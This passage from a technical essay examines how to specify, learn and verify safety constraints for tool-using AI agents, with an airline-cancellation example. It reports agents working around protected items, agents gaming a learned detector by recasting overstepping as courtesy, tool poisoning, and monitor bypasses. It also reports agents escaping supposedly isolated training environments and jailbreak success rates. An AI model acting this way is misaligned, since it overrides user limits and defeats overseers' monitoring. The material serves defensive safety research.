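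Comparison also fails if every translator makes the same mistake, because *NeuroSTAR* then stops and returns the wrong formula. Saha and colleagues accept this because, in their tests, the models were all wrong together much less often than they were all right together. That may not hold for a rulebook that leaves something important unstated, since every model then has to fill the gap and they may well fill it the same way.

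When the translations keep disagreeing, the text may have more than one reasonable reading, and a developer has to ask its author which one is meant. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats such disagreement as a sign of ambiguity and uses the distinguishing cases to prompt a clearer wording. It also uses a solver to find rules that contradict each other, can never apply, or are already implied by the others. In a published specification for dialysis, it flagged 2 of 64 requirements as redundant. These checks would not flag the faulty flown-flight formula, which is consistent, applies to every cancellation and forbids some of them.

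In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check whether a formula faithfully translates a written rule. A model translates the formula back into English and formalises that English again, and a formal tool tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the method identifies which step went wrong and tries to repair it. They evaluated the method on two Texas legal codes.

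An omission can survive the round trip, though. The faulty formula translates into English as "every cancellation must follow a check that found no flown flights", and a model could easily turn this back into the same faulty formula. The English version is still useful, because a person can compare it with the rulebook and notice that it doesn't mention the reservation.

### Reviewing the rules clause by clause

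Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their translation into formal rules is not guaranteed to be correct, and call for two checks before a monitor enforces the result. *Coverage* means that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. Going through the rulebook sentence by sentence would reveal that the limit of one tool call at a time is missing. *Faithfulness* means that the text justifies every formal rule. Going through the formulas would reveal a rule that the model invented.

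The reviewer also has to match each part of a sentence to a part of its formula. In one of their examples, the text forbids a message if it goes to an external recipient, an untrusted source has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. The formal rule has exactly three conditions, one for each of these. In the flown-flight rule, the words "on that reservation" have no counterpart in the faulty formula. A reviewer who checks only that the sentence has a formula would miss the omission.

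A carefully translated rulebook can work well. On *$\tau^2$-Bench*, FORGE raised the average task success of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. But the benchmark grades outcomes, so a high score doesn't show that the translation is complete. Agents looked up product information before authenticating the customer in 17 unmonitored retail trials, and 13 of those still received full marks.

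### A commercial translation service

Amazon Web Services offers a public service called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a company's written policy into logic and uses it to check a chatbot's answers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. The paper's first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reports that organisations in education, finance and logistics have adopted the service. The service can reject a false statement that a customer is due a refund, but it doesn't check tool calls, so the airline would still need a monitor to stop the agent from issuing one.

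The service first splits the policy into passages. A language model translates each passage into variables and rules, and the service then combines them, merging variables that appear to mean the same thing. Before using the result, the company can review it in several ways:

- Automatic checks flag unused variables and rules that contradict each other.
- A solver generates test cases with known answers, and the company compares these with what it intended.
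- People can read each rule in "if … then …" sentences, which a fixed template produces so that no language model can introduce a new error.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. By default, all three translations must support the same claim. A solver then approves the answer only if the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. If the translations disagree, the service returns two of them, along with a case that fits one but not the other.

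An and colleagues tested this on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, using policies that no person had corrected. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. They report this as 99.4% soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals.

| | One translation | Three translations that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Correct approvals | 317 | 169 |
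| Share of valid answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

The 99.4% is easy to misread, because a service that approved nothing would score 100%. About one approval in 18 was wrong, and the service approved only one valid answer in seven. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards caution, but they argue that this is right for regulated industries because a rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. With human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

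Requiring the three translations of the chatbot's answer to agree catches translation errors, but all three rely on the same version of the policy. If that version lacks a condition, the translations can agree and still lead to a wrong approval.

An and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy to study this part of the problem. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation did not connect the exceptions to the general rule, so it produced contradictory rules. The policy also offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that question.

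After people spent several hours revising the policy, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 on a set of 62 test cases, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The set contained only 18 answers that the service should have rejected, and only about a third of the test cases were new to the people who revised the policy. Even if all 18 had been new and independent, zero wrong approvals would be compatible with a wrong-approval rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence.

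Human review also takes a lot of work when documents are long. In another test, the service turned 274 pages into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. An and colleagues say that carefully inspecting every rule gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when many complex rules interact.

### Starting from losses

All these methods compare formulas with a text, so they can't find rules that are missing from the text. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) start instead from the harm an agent could do. They adapt *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, which safety engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles to find dangers in how the parts of a system interact, even when those parts work correctly on their own.

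In one example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. This disclosure happens even though every tool works as intended and no attacker is involved.

The analysis begins with the people affected and what they value, then works towards a rule. The same questions can be asked about the airline agent:

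| Question | Calendar agent | Airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | The user and the other attendees | The customer and a companion on the same booking |
| What do they value? | The user's privacy | The companion's flight home |
| What could they lose? | Colleagues learn about a medical appointment | The companion has no flight |
| What could the agent do to cause this? | Put a private detail in an email | Cancel the whole booking when one passenger asks |
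| What rule would prevent it? | Keep private details out of emails unless the user authorises them | Get the companion's agreement first |

The developers then decide which losses matter enough to address and turn the resulting requirements into formal rules. Doshi and colleagues derive two for the calendar agent. The *data-flow* rule keeps information, and anything the agent derives from it, private to an event's attendees unless the user confirms otherwise. The *ordering* rule requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after it changes an event.

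Even this translation changes the meaning slightly. The original requirement was to notify the *other* attendees promptly, but the ordering rule covers *every* attendee, so the agent must also email the user if the user is attending.

Combined rules can also block all useful work. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent needs that list to find a clash, and the ordering rule requires emails after every change. An agent under both rules could never find a clash and then move the meeting. A consistency check would not reveal this, because an agent that does nothing satisfies both rules.

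Doshi and colleagues demonstrated their approach only on a formal model of the agent, its tools and the messages between them. They wrote the model in Alloy, a language whose analyser examines every possible trace up to a fixed size. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found traces that leaked private data. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants, so the rules did not prevent leaks simply by blocking everything. The result covers only traces within the size limit and assumes that the data is labelled correctly.

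Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that tools must label their capabilities, the confidentiality of their data and how far to trust their output. A separate program would use these labels to block a call, allow it, require a further call or ask the user. They had not yet built this program, so they have no results from a running agent.

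Doshi and colleagues also did not test how many hazards the analysis finds or misses. The analysis depends on people thinking of the right stakeholders and losses, so a team that forgets the companion on the booking will not write a rule to protect that person. They recommend the method for agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

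## Learning a constraint set that nobody can write down

Suppose the airline wants its agent to do no more than the customer wanted. An experienced clerk can usually recognise a breach, such as the agent upgrading a seat when the customer asked only to move one flight to Tuesday. But the clerk could not list every such case in advance, so there is no complete set of written rules to translate into formulas. The airline does have records of clerks doing the job properly.

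*Inverse constraint learning* aims to infer a constraint from a given reward and recorded runs of an expert who obeys that constraint. In ordinary constrained training, the reward and the constraint are both given, and the goal is to find a policy.

### Inferring a ban from a detour

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. A lion occupies the lower one, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. A learner whose simulator has no lion would take the shorter route and be eaten in the real world. If the learner notices that the expert gave up reward by taking the longer route, it can infer that the lower bridge is off limits.

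Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that the expert chooses among the permitted runs at random, but favours those with a higher reward. A permitted run $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted runs. A ban removes runs from this sum, which makes the remaining runs more likely. The best ban therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing anything the expert did.

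Suppose the reward favours short runs. With no ban, the model predicts that clerks cancel without a check in 70% of runs, check once in 25% and check twice in 5%. In all 20 recorded runs, the clerks check once.

| Ban | Probability of each recorded run | Likelihood of all 20 runs, compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 |
| Cancelling without a check | 83% | 29 billion times higher |
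| Checking twice | 26% | 2.8 times higher |
| Both | 100% | 1.1 trillion times higher |

The records strongly support a ban on unchecked cancellations. But they are best fit by also banning second checks, even though a second check is harmless. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search always forbids everything the expert did not do. Their method adds one ban at a time and stops when the next ban would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related remedy, a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

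The stopping point is a compromise, so the method can still add spurious bans. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, it found the obstacle but also added three bans that didn't exist. It can also miss real bans, because it rejects any ban that even one demonstration breaks. If one careless clerk in the records made an unchecked cancellation, the method would reject the ban on unchecked cancellations.

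Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network that scores each action in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). They repeatedly train a policy under the current scores, compare its runs with the expert's, and lower the scores of actions that only the policy takes. The scores don't depend on earlier steps, so the network could learn the flown-flight rule only if the state included the history. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. Its experiments gave every method the features that the true constraint depends on.

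While these methods explore, they may break the rule they are trying to learn. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this in simulated robot tasks. They use safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves, use that model to generate nearby runs with a higher reward, and treat those runs as evidence of what is forbidden, without having to carry them out. A developer could try something similar on a copy of the airline's database, but the method relies on gradients, which reservation numbers do not have. It also assumes that the expert is close to optimal, so a shortcut that the clerks don't know about would look forbidden.

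### When nobody takes an action

An action that never appears in the records may be forbidden or just useless. Scobee and Sastry's grid world forbids moving diagonally up and to the left, but the goal is to the right, so an agent would hardly ever make that move anyway. The method correctly gave almost no weight to the move's absence from 100 demonstrations, but as a result it left the forbidden move permitted.

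A constraint learned from clerks' records could be dangerous for the airline. Clerks never delete a stranger's booking, but doing so wouldn't help with most requests, so their records are weak evidence that it is forbidden. If the agent later has to find a seat on a full flight, deleting a stranger's booking becomes useful, and the learned constraint may permit it. The developer needs records of tasks where the deletion would have helped and the clerks still didn't do it, not more records of ordinary requests.

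Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a behavior reflects a constraint or a reward. If clerks never refund more than the fare, the airline may forbid it, or the clerks may want to save money. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known. That assumption is awkward for a rule against overstepping, because it is unclear what the customer wanted.

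### Safe sets from safe demonstrations

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) work out which policies must be safe if all the demonstrators were safe, rather than guessing which actions missing from the demonstrations are forbidden. The demonstrators may have different, unknown aims and need not pursue them optimally.

The method describes each policy by its average totals per run for certain features, such as bookings changed and messages sent. It assumes every constraint is *linear*, meaning that it limits a weighted sum of these averages. Suppose one clerk changes two bookings per run and sends no messages, which gives the point $(2,0)$. Another changes none and sends three messages, which gives $(0,3)$. An agent that copies one of the two with equal probability averages $(1,1.5)$.

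Take any limit $ax+by\le c$ that both clerks meet. Then $2a\le c$ and $3b\le c$, so

$$a\cdot 1+b\cdot 1.5=\tfrac12(2a)+\tfrac12(3b)\le c$$

The mixture is therefore safe under every linear limit that both clerks satisfy, including limits nobody has thought of. A policy that averages $(2,3)$ has no such guarantee. For example, the airline might require $3x+2y\le 6$. Both clerks reach this limit without exceeding it, but the policy's value is 12. The demonstrations cannot rule out such a limit.

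With more demonstrators, the safe set contains the *convex hull* of their points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Lindner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. In this example, even doing nothing, at $(0,0)$, is outside the set, because the clerks' behaviour also fits a minimum requirement, $3x+2y\ge 6$. If the developer knows that doing less of either thing is never less safe, the safe set also includes every point below the line between the two clerks.

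The guarantee covers only averages, so an agent at $(1,1.5)$ could send 30 messages in one run out of 20 and none in the others. The developer must also estimate each demonstrator's averages from a sample. With 10 features, five true limits, 100 demonstrators, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound from Lindner and colleagues requires about 46,000 runs from each demonstrator.

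In their grid worlds, the method always returned safe policies, but methods based on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward instead of a constraint, did not always do so. One reason is that an inferred reward, like a fixed penalty, cannot make the best mixture of the earlier policies A and B score higher than A alone.

The method also learned constraints at a simulated road junction from demonstrations of cars turning left or right, then used them to drive straight on safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well.

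### Features for tool calls

For a software agent, the guarantee depends on choosing the right features. Suppose the developer counts only cancellations and successful No-Flown checks, and every clerk averages one of each. An agent that checks RES456 and then cancels RES123 has the same averages, so it lies in the safe set, yet it breaks the flown-flight rule in every run. The theorem does not apply because the cost is not a weighted sum of those two features.

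The developer could add a feature that counts cancellations without a valid check. Every clerk and every mixture of clerks averages zero on it. A count cannot be negative, so an average of zero means essentially no improper cancellations. But somebody has to write down the rule to define this feature.

For overstepping, the developer could choose features that are relevant but not decisive, such as the number of changed records the customer never mentioned, money spent beyond the agreed amount, messages to people outside the conversation, and changes the agent cannot undo.

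*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses features of this general kind. For coding agents, the features include whether an action runs a destructive command, touches a system file or sends data to a website. The method starts with rules written by experts and traces labelled as safe or unsafe. It finds the traces where the rules and labels disagree, looks for features that separate the false alarms from the missed violations, and edits the rules accordingly, for example by adding an exception for temporary files.

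On 291 traces from coding and household-robot agents, the edited rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe traces the rules catch, and a perfect score is 1. The rules remain readable, but they can only use features from a library of 16 to 24 per domain. If no feature records whether the customer mentioned a booking, no edit can make the rules depend on that.

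*SHE* (2026) stores forbidden and allowed cases side by side for each safety boundary. This may suit rules that people find easier to recognise than to state.

### Boundaries inside a language model

A language model already computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for everything it reads or writes. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses these activations as features. Its method, the Safety Polytope, uses the same geometry as Lindner and colleagues. A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a cube, and each side corresponds to one linear limit.

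They run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at the end of each text, and convert these into a list of features $f$ with a small extra layer. Training then fits up to several dozen limits of the form

$$\phi_k\cdot f\le \xi_k$$

so that safe texts meet all the limits and each unsafe text breaks at least one. When the model is about to write the next word, the program checks the limits. If the activations break one, it looks for the smallest change that brings them back inside, and the model continues from there. The model's weights stay the same.

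Chen, As and Krause tested this on nine kinds of attack that try to make a model produce harmful text:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Safety Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, each model was trained on data from the three attacks that worked best against it, so the attacks used to test it included familiar kinds as well as new ones. Ministral-8B also responded to many attacks with incoherent text, which is harmless but worse than a sensible refusal.

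The proof for safe demonstrations does not apply to the Safety Polytope. Lindner and colleagues' method stays inside the convex hull of safe examples, whereas the Safety Polytope places its boundaries between safe and unsafe examples and can misplace them. It classified only 84% to 91% of held-out texts correctly, depending on the model. Chen, As and Krause acknowledge lacking a rigorous theory of the method.

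The tests used text, and tool calls may be harder. A violent sentence may leave a recognisable pattern in the activations, but the call Cancel-Resv("RES123") is the same whether or not the customer has flown. As with the barrier filter, a correction could also change the wrong thing, since the nearest "safe" activations might produce a different reservation number. The developer also needs access to the activations, which companies that offer models only over the internet usually don't provide.

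### Constraints that a model proposes

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the missing constraints for each task. It aims to stop agents from pursuing a goal so hard that they cause harm. Before the agent starts, the model lists three to five specific constraints, such as "do not delete protected files", and the program adds them to the task. The model then proposes several possible actions or texts, combines the better ones and varies the worse ones. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the agent stops.

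Wan and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks with tools such as email and to-do lists. GPT-4 judged whether each run was unsafe. They compared LCO with Self Defense, in which the model checks its own proposals, and Goal Priority, which tells it to put safety first:

| Model | Unsafe runs, no safeguard | Self Defense | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.69% | 9.86% | 6.99% | 6.99% |
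| GPT-4 | 22.22% | 6.99% | 16.23% | 6.99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.53% | 16.67% | 17.36% | 4.17% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.10% | 9.79% | 14.58% | 6.29% |

LCO had the lowest rate or tied for it with every model, and the agents were about as helpful with it as without it. But a second table in the same paper lists different rates for LCO, 2.08% for GPT-3.5 and 0.69% for GPT-4, without explanation, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is.

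One of their examples is also weaker than it looks, because the simulator gave the two agents different to-do lists. Both agents had to delete every item with "Test" in its title. The ordinary agent found a protected item and tried to change the item's status so that it could delete it. The LCO agent stopped without trying anything similar, but its items were linked to other workflows and the simulator never told it that an item was protected, so it did not have the same reason to try a workaround.

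In another experiment, the agent rewrote tweets to attract more attention. GPT-4's tweets became more toxic over successive versions in 76% of the sequences without a safeguard and in 36.73% with LCO. LCO used scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, to select which drafts to build on. Wan and colleagues also used Perspective to measure the result, so part of the improvement could come from toxic tweets that Perspective doesn't detect.

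They tested GPT-4o more directly on a set of choices that people had answered, and it picked the right action 92.5% of the time. That supports using it as a judge, but does not show whether the proposed constraints were correct or complete. The main experiments did not show this either, because they measured only the constraints' effects.

### Three responses to remaining doubt

Whatever method a developer uses, the safety of some actions will remain uncertain. The most cautious response is to forbid everything not known to be safe. Lindner and colleagues do this by restricting the agent to the convex hull of the demonstrations. At the simulated junction, when the safe set was small, their optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy in it. The car then used a default controller that kept it stopped in front of the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. Similarly, an airline agent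 could hand every unfamiliar request to a human.

The agent could also carry out calls that the learned rule clearly allows, block those it clearly forbids, and ask a person about the rest. Ma, Zhou and colleagues propose using people's approvals and rejections as labels, which can improve the rule. But a person who judges each call separately could reasonably approve two calls that are harmful together. In one of the researchers' examples, reading a password file is harmless and contacting an outside service is routine, but doing one after the other may leak the password.

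A third response is to limit *side effects*, meaning changes that the task does not require, and to treat irreversible changes with special care. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a task in which the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. The reward the agent sees does not depend on what happens to the box.

For the airline, the monitor could run each proposed call on a copy of the database and count the changed records that the customer never mentioned. It could block calls whose count exceeds a limit and require confirmation for anything the agent cannot undo. The monitor should compare the result with a second copy in which the agent did nothing. If it used the database's state at the start of the run instead, it would also count other clerks' changes, and an agent trained to keep the count low could learn to reverse those changes.

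A limit on changes needs no full list of forbidden actions, but the number of changes is a poor measure of harm. The calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment changed only the meeting and sent a short email, so almost any limit on changed records would have allowed it. A strict ban on irreversible changes would also stop an agent from cancelling a ticket at the customer's request, because the seat may go to somebody else within minutes.

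### Optimising against a flawed cost

Errors in a learned cost function matter more once it is used in training. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10% of runs because customers tend to rate those runs highly. A learned detector catches 95% of these cases but misses those the agent describes as a courtesy, so at first only 0.5% of runs contain undetected overstepping.

Training with a Lagrange multiplier penalizes the kinds of overstepping that the detector catches, but not courtesies, which it misses. If the agent switches entirely to courtesies, it may still overstep in 10% of runs, but the detector records no violations, so the multiplier falls. The detector's catch rate has then dropped from 95% to zero, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

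Choosing among candidates can have the same effect without any training. In the tweet experiment, LCO chose from nine candidates. Suppose each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being harmful in a way that the judge mistakes for the best answer. Then in 37% of cases, at least one of the nine is harmful in this way, and the judge picks a harmful answer.

Some certificates remain valid even when the learned cost or rule misses a harm, but they do not cover that harm. For example, HC-RLHF bounds only the average of its learned cost, and a monitor that enforces a learned rule exactly guarantees only compliance with that rule.

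A correction for the judge's errors is valid only if the developer measures those errors on the final policy. If training reduces the share of violations that the judge catches from 80% to 10%, a detected violation rate of 1% corresponds to a total rate of 10% instead of 1.25%.

A bound on the detector's average error also weakens when the policy changes, by a factor of up to 38 in the earlier example with 20 calls. A bound that held for every possible run would still hold after any amount of training, but it is very hard to prove one for a network that reads free text.

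The guarantee from safe demonstrations also holds, because it covers every policy training could pick from the safe set. But it still depends on the features. Training could produce the agent that checks one reservation and cancels another, because neither of the two counts would penalize it.

The developer can avoid relying on the learned cost by freezing the trained policy and having people judge new runs. As before, if they find no violations in 299 runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the policy breaks the rule in at most 1% of runs, however flawed the cost used in training was. This suits a rule that people can't state, provided they recognise violations when they see them. If they notice only half of the violations, the bound doubles to 2%. If the developer trains the policy further on their verdicts, the updated policy needs a new test.

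## What a certificate assumes about the software around the agent

Freezing a policy does not freeze the software around it. The airline's database changes all day, sometimes between two calls in the same run. Suppose a customer asks to cancel RES123 while she waits to board its first flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:35 | The agent calls No-Flown("RES123"), which returns "true" |
| 9:36 | The agent asks the customer to confirm the cancellation |
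| 9:40 | The flight departs with the customer on board |
| 9:44 | The customer confirms from her seat |
| 9:45 | The agent calls Cancel-Resv("RES123", "other"), which cancels the trip |

The agent has cancelled a trip that the customer is halfway through, which is what the airline wanted to prevent. But the trace satisfies the flown-flight formula because a successful check on the same reservation came first, so a monitor would allow the call and a verifier would approve the plan.

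Let $F(r,t)$ mean that the customer has flown some part of reservation $r$ by time $t$. The check at time $t'$ establishes that $F(r,t')$ is false. The airline needs $F(r,t)$ to be false at the later time $t$ when the agent cancels, which follows only if no flight on the reservation left in between. A formula that required a check within the last 60 seconds would make this more likely, but a flight could still leave in that time.

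Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in language-model agents and proposes three countermeasures. The first rewrites the user's prompt so that the agent is less likely to plan a vulnerable sequence. The second uses GPT-4o to check every ordered pair of tools and label those in which the first call could be a check that goes out of date before the second. The third replaces each such pair with a single fused tool, which removes the model's reasoning step between the two calls. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three together reduced the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

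### Transactions and conditional writes

Combining No-Flown and Cancel-Resv would shorten the gap from ten minutes to a few milliseconds. Eliminating the gap requires the database to treat the two operations as one.

A *transaction* is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. At the strictest setting, the outcome is the same as if all transactions had run one after another. If the check and the cancellation belong to one transaction, the database records the departure either before both, in which case the check fails, or after both. But if the transaction stays open while the customer takes eight minutes to reply, it may hold up everyone else who needs those records, or the database may abandon it.

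A *conditional write* suits conversations better. The agent runs the check, talks to the customer, and then sends a cancellation that the database carries out only if a condition still holds. For example, the agent might read version 17 of the reservation and request a cancellation that goes through only if the version is still 17. This works only if a departure changes the version number. If the airline keeps departures in a separate table, RES123 will still be at version 17 after the plane has left. The cancellation then needs a short transaction that covers both tables.

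Neither method helps if the database is out of date. If the plane leaves at 9:40 and the airline records the departure at 9:46, a correctly executed transaction at 9:43 still cancels a trip in progress. The airline could refuse all cancellations in the last hour before departure, but this would also turn away some customers who never boarded.

Sometimes an agent can use neither method. A transaction normally covers one database, so it cannot include a refund through a card company's separate system. An agent that works through a website can only read the page and then press a button, and the page may change in between. The same survey describes follow-up work that found this flaw to be common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents.

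In such cases, the agent can check again just before the cancellation and once more afterwards. A flown flight can't become unflown, so if the records are up to date and No-Flown still returns "true" after the cancellation, the trip was unflown when the agent cancelled it. If it returns "false", the airline can try to reinstate the ticket. The final check only finds a mistake after it has happened, so it doesn't help when the action can't be undone, as with a sent email or a seat that somebody else has already bought.

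### Four assumptions to test

An agent can cancel a partly flown trip by breaking the formula, or by obeying it when an assumption about the software is false. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{bad cancellation})\ \le\ \Pr(\text{formula broken})+\Pr(\text{an assumption fails})$$

A working monitor can bring the first term to zero. The second needs its own evidence, and developers can test for the most likely failures:

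| Assumption | How it could fail at the airline | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes through the monitored interface | The agent can run scripts on a machine that stores a database password | Compare the database's own log of changes with the monitor's log |
| Tool contracts stay true after updates | A new version of No-Flown returns "true" when the flight-status service is down | Run the contract tests on every release, with that service switched off |
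| The training copy behaves like the live system | The clock in the copy stands still, so no flight ever departs | Replay recorded live calls on the copy and compare the results |
| Other users and agents do not change the result | A flight departs between the check and the cancellation | Insert such a change between each pair of calls |

For the first assumption, letting only the monitor's account change bookings is safer than looking for bypasses afterwards, because even careful developers miss some. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its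 production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Contracts are a particular problem when outsiders write the tools. The survey on coding agents cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The study found ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description misleads the agent, in 5.5%. A certificate should therefore name the version of every tool it covers and lapse when any of these tools changes.

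A training copy can be accurate on average but wrong about the calls that matter for safety. If cancellations on the day of departure make up one call in a thousand, a copy that gets all of them wrong can still predict 99.9% of results correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works on models that predict the consequences of actions, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

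Checking a short run for interference takes fairly few tests. The permitted trace for RES123 has four calls, so inserting five kinds of outside change into each of the three gaps between them takes 15 tests. The tests should also include a second copy of the agent. If two agents each look up a customer's refunds, find none, and refund the full fare, both obey a rule against refunding more than the fare, but the customer gets twice the fare back.

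### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general framework in which such assumptions go into the *world model*, the description of the environment that the verifier uses to check the safety specification. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also be conservative, meaning it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not.

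In the airline example, a conservative world model would allow a flight to depart between any two calls. The specification would require that no flight on the reservation has been flown at the moment of cancellation. The verifier would then reject a plan that calls No-Flown and later Cancel-Resv, because a flight could depart between the two calls, but accept a plan that uses a correct conditional write. With the original formula, the verifier would have approved both plans.

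A world model is arguably easier to build for software than for a robot, because the environment is itself code and so much of the model already exists. An engineer has to estimate a cart's friction, but the code behind Cancel-Resv describes exactly what it does, and a developer can read it, copy it and run it as often as necessary.

One objection is that the complete code, which includes the database engine and the operating system, is far too large to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. The flown-flight rule doesn't depend on meal choices, so the model can leave them out. But somebody has to decide what is relevant, and that is easy to get wrong. A developer who wants to keep Ana's data from Ben might well forget the comment field on Ben's booking.

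The environment also includes people, whose behavior is not defined by code. For the flown-flight rule, a conservative model avoids having to predict what customers and clerks will do by allowing them to do anything the software permits, at any time. The same approach fails for a rule that the agent must not mislead customers, because if a customer might misunderstand any message in any way, the verifier has to reject every message.

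The airline can't read the code behind third-party services, and the owners can change it overnight. Suppose a refund request to the card company gets no reply. The refund may or may not have gone through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a set of world models, so the verifier could require a plan to be safe whether or not the first refund went through. It would then accept a plan that sends a second request only if the card company promises to treat requests with the same reference number as one. The proof still depends on the company keeping that promise, but the airline now knows which promise it is relying on.

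Unknown faults raise the hardest objection to answer, because a model can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a partial answer, proposing that agents learn a predictive model of their environment, build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and correct both as they find deviations. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error of such a simplification. However, the measured error covers only situations the agent has already met, and training can push an agent towards a fault that earns reward.

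Such faults can survive even in public code. While testing its defences, OpenAI recently found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version had been released at the time. A world model based on the latest source code would have been wrong about the software people were running.

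The proposal is most useful for a rule about the airline's own records, with a short list of tools and a conservative model of how everyone else behaves. The more a rule concerns other companies' systems or what people think, the more the guarantee depends on assumptions that the verifier cannot check.

### How a safety case differs from a proof

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a *safety case* also has to argue that the premises are true. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses structured argument and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the setting where it operates. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term similarly, as a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy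 in a given context.

A safety case for the airline agent could contain a proof about its plans, the access settings that stop it from bypassing the monitor, the results of the contract tests, and an estimate of how often departure records reach the database late. A reviewer could accept the proof and still reject the case because the estimate came from one quiet week. No proof can determine how many bad cancellations are acceptable, so the reviewer has to decide that too.

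A newly discovered fault can also undermine the safety case without invalidating the proof. If No-Flown turns out to return "true" whenever the status service is down, the proof is still valid, but the airline has to repair the safety case before relying on the agent again.

### Safety cases for training runs

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing reached real systems from environments that people had believed were isolated or correctly configured. A certificate for the finished policy comes too late to prevent this, so both companies tightened their control of training.

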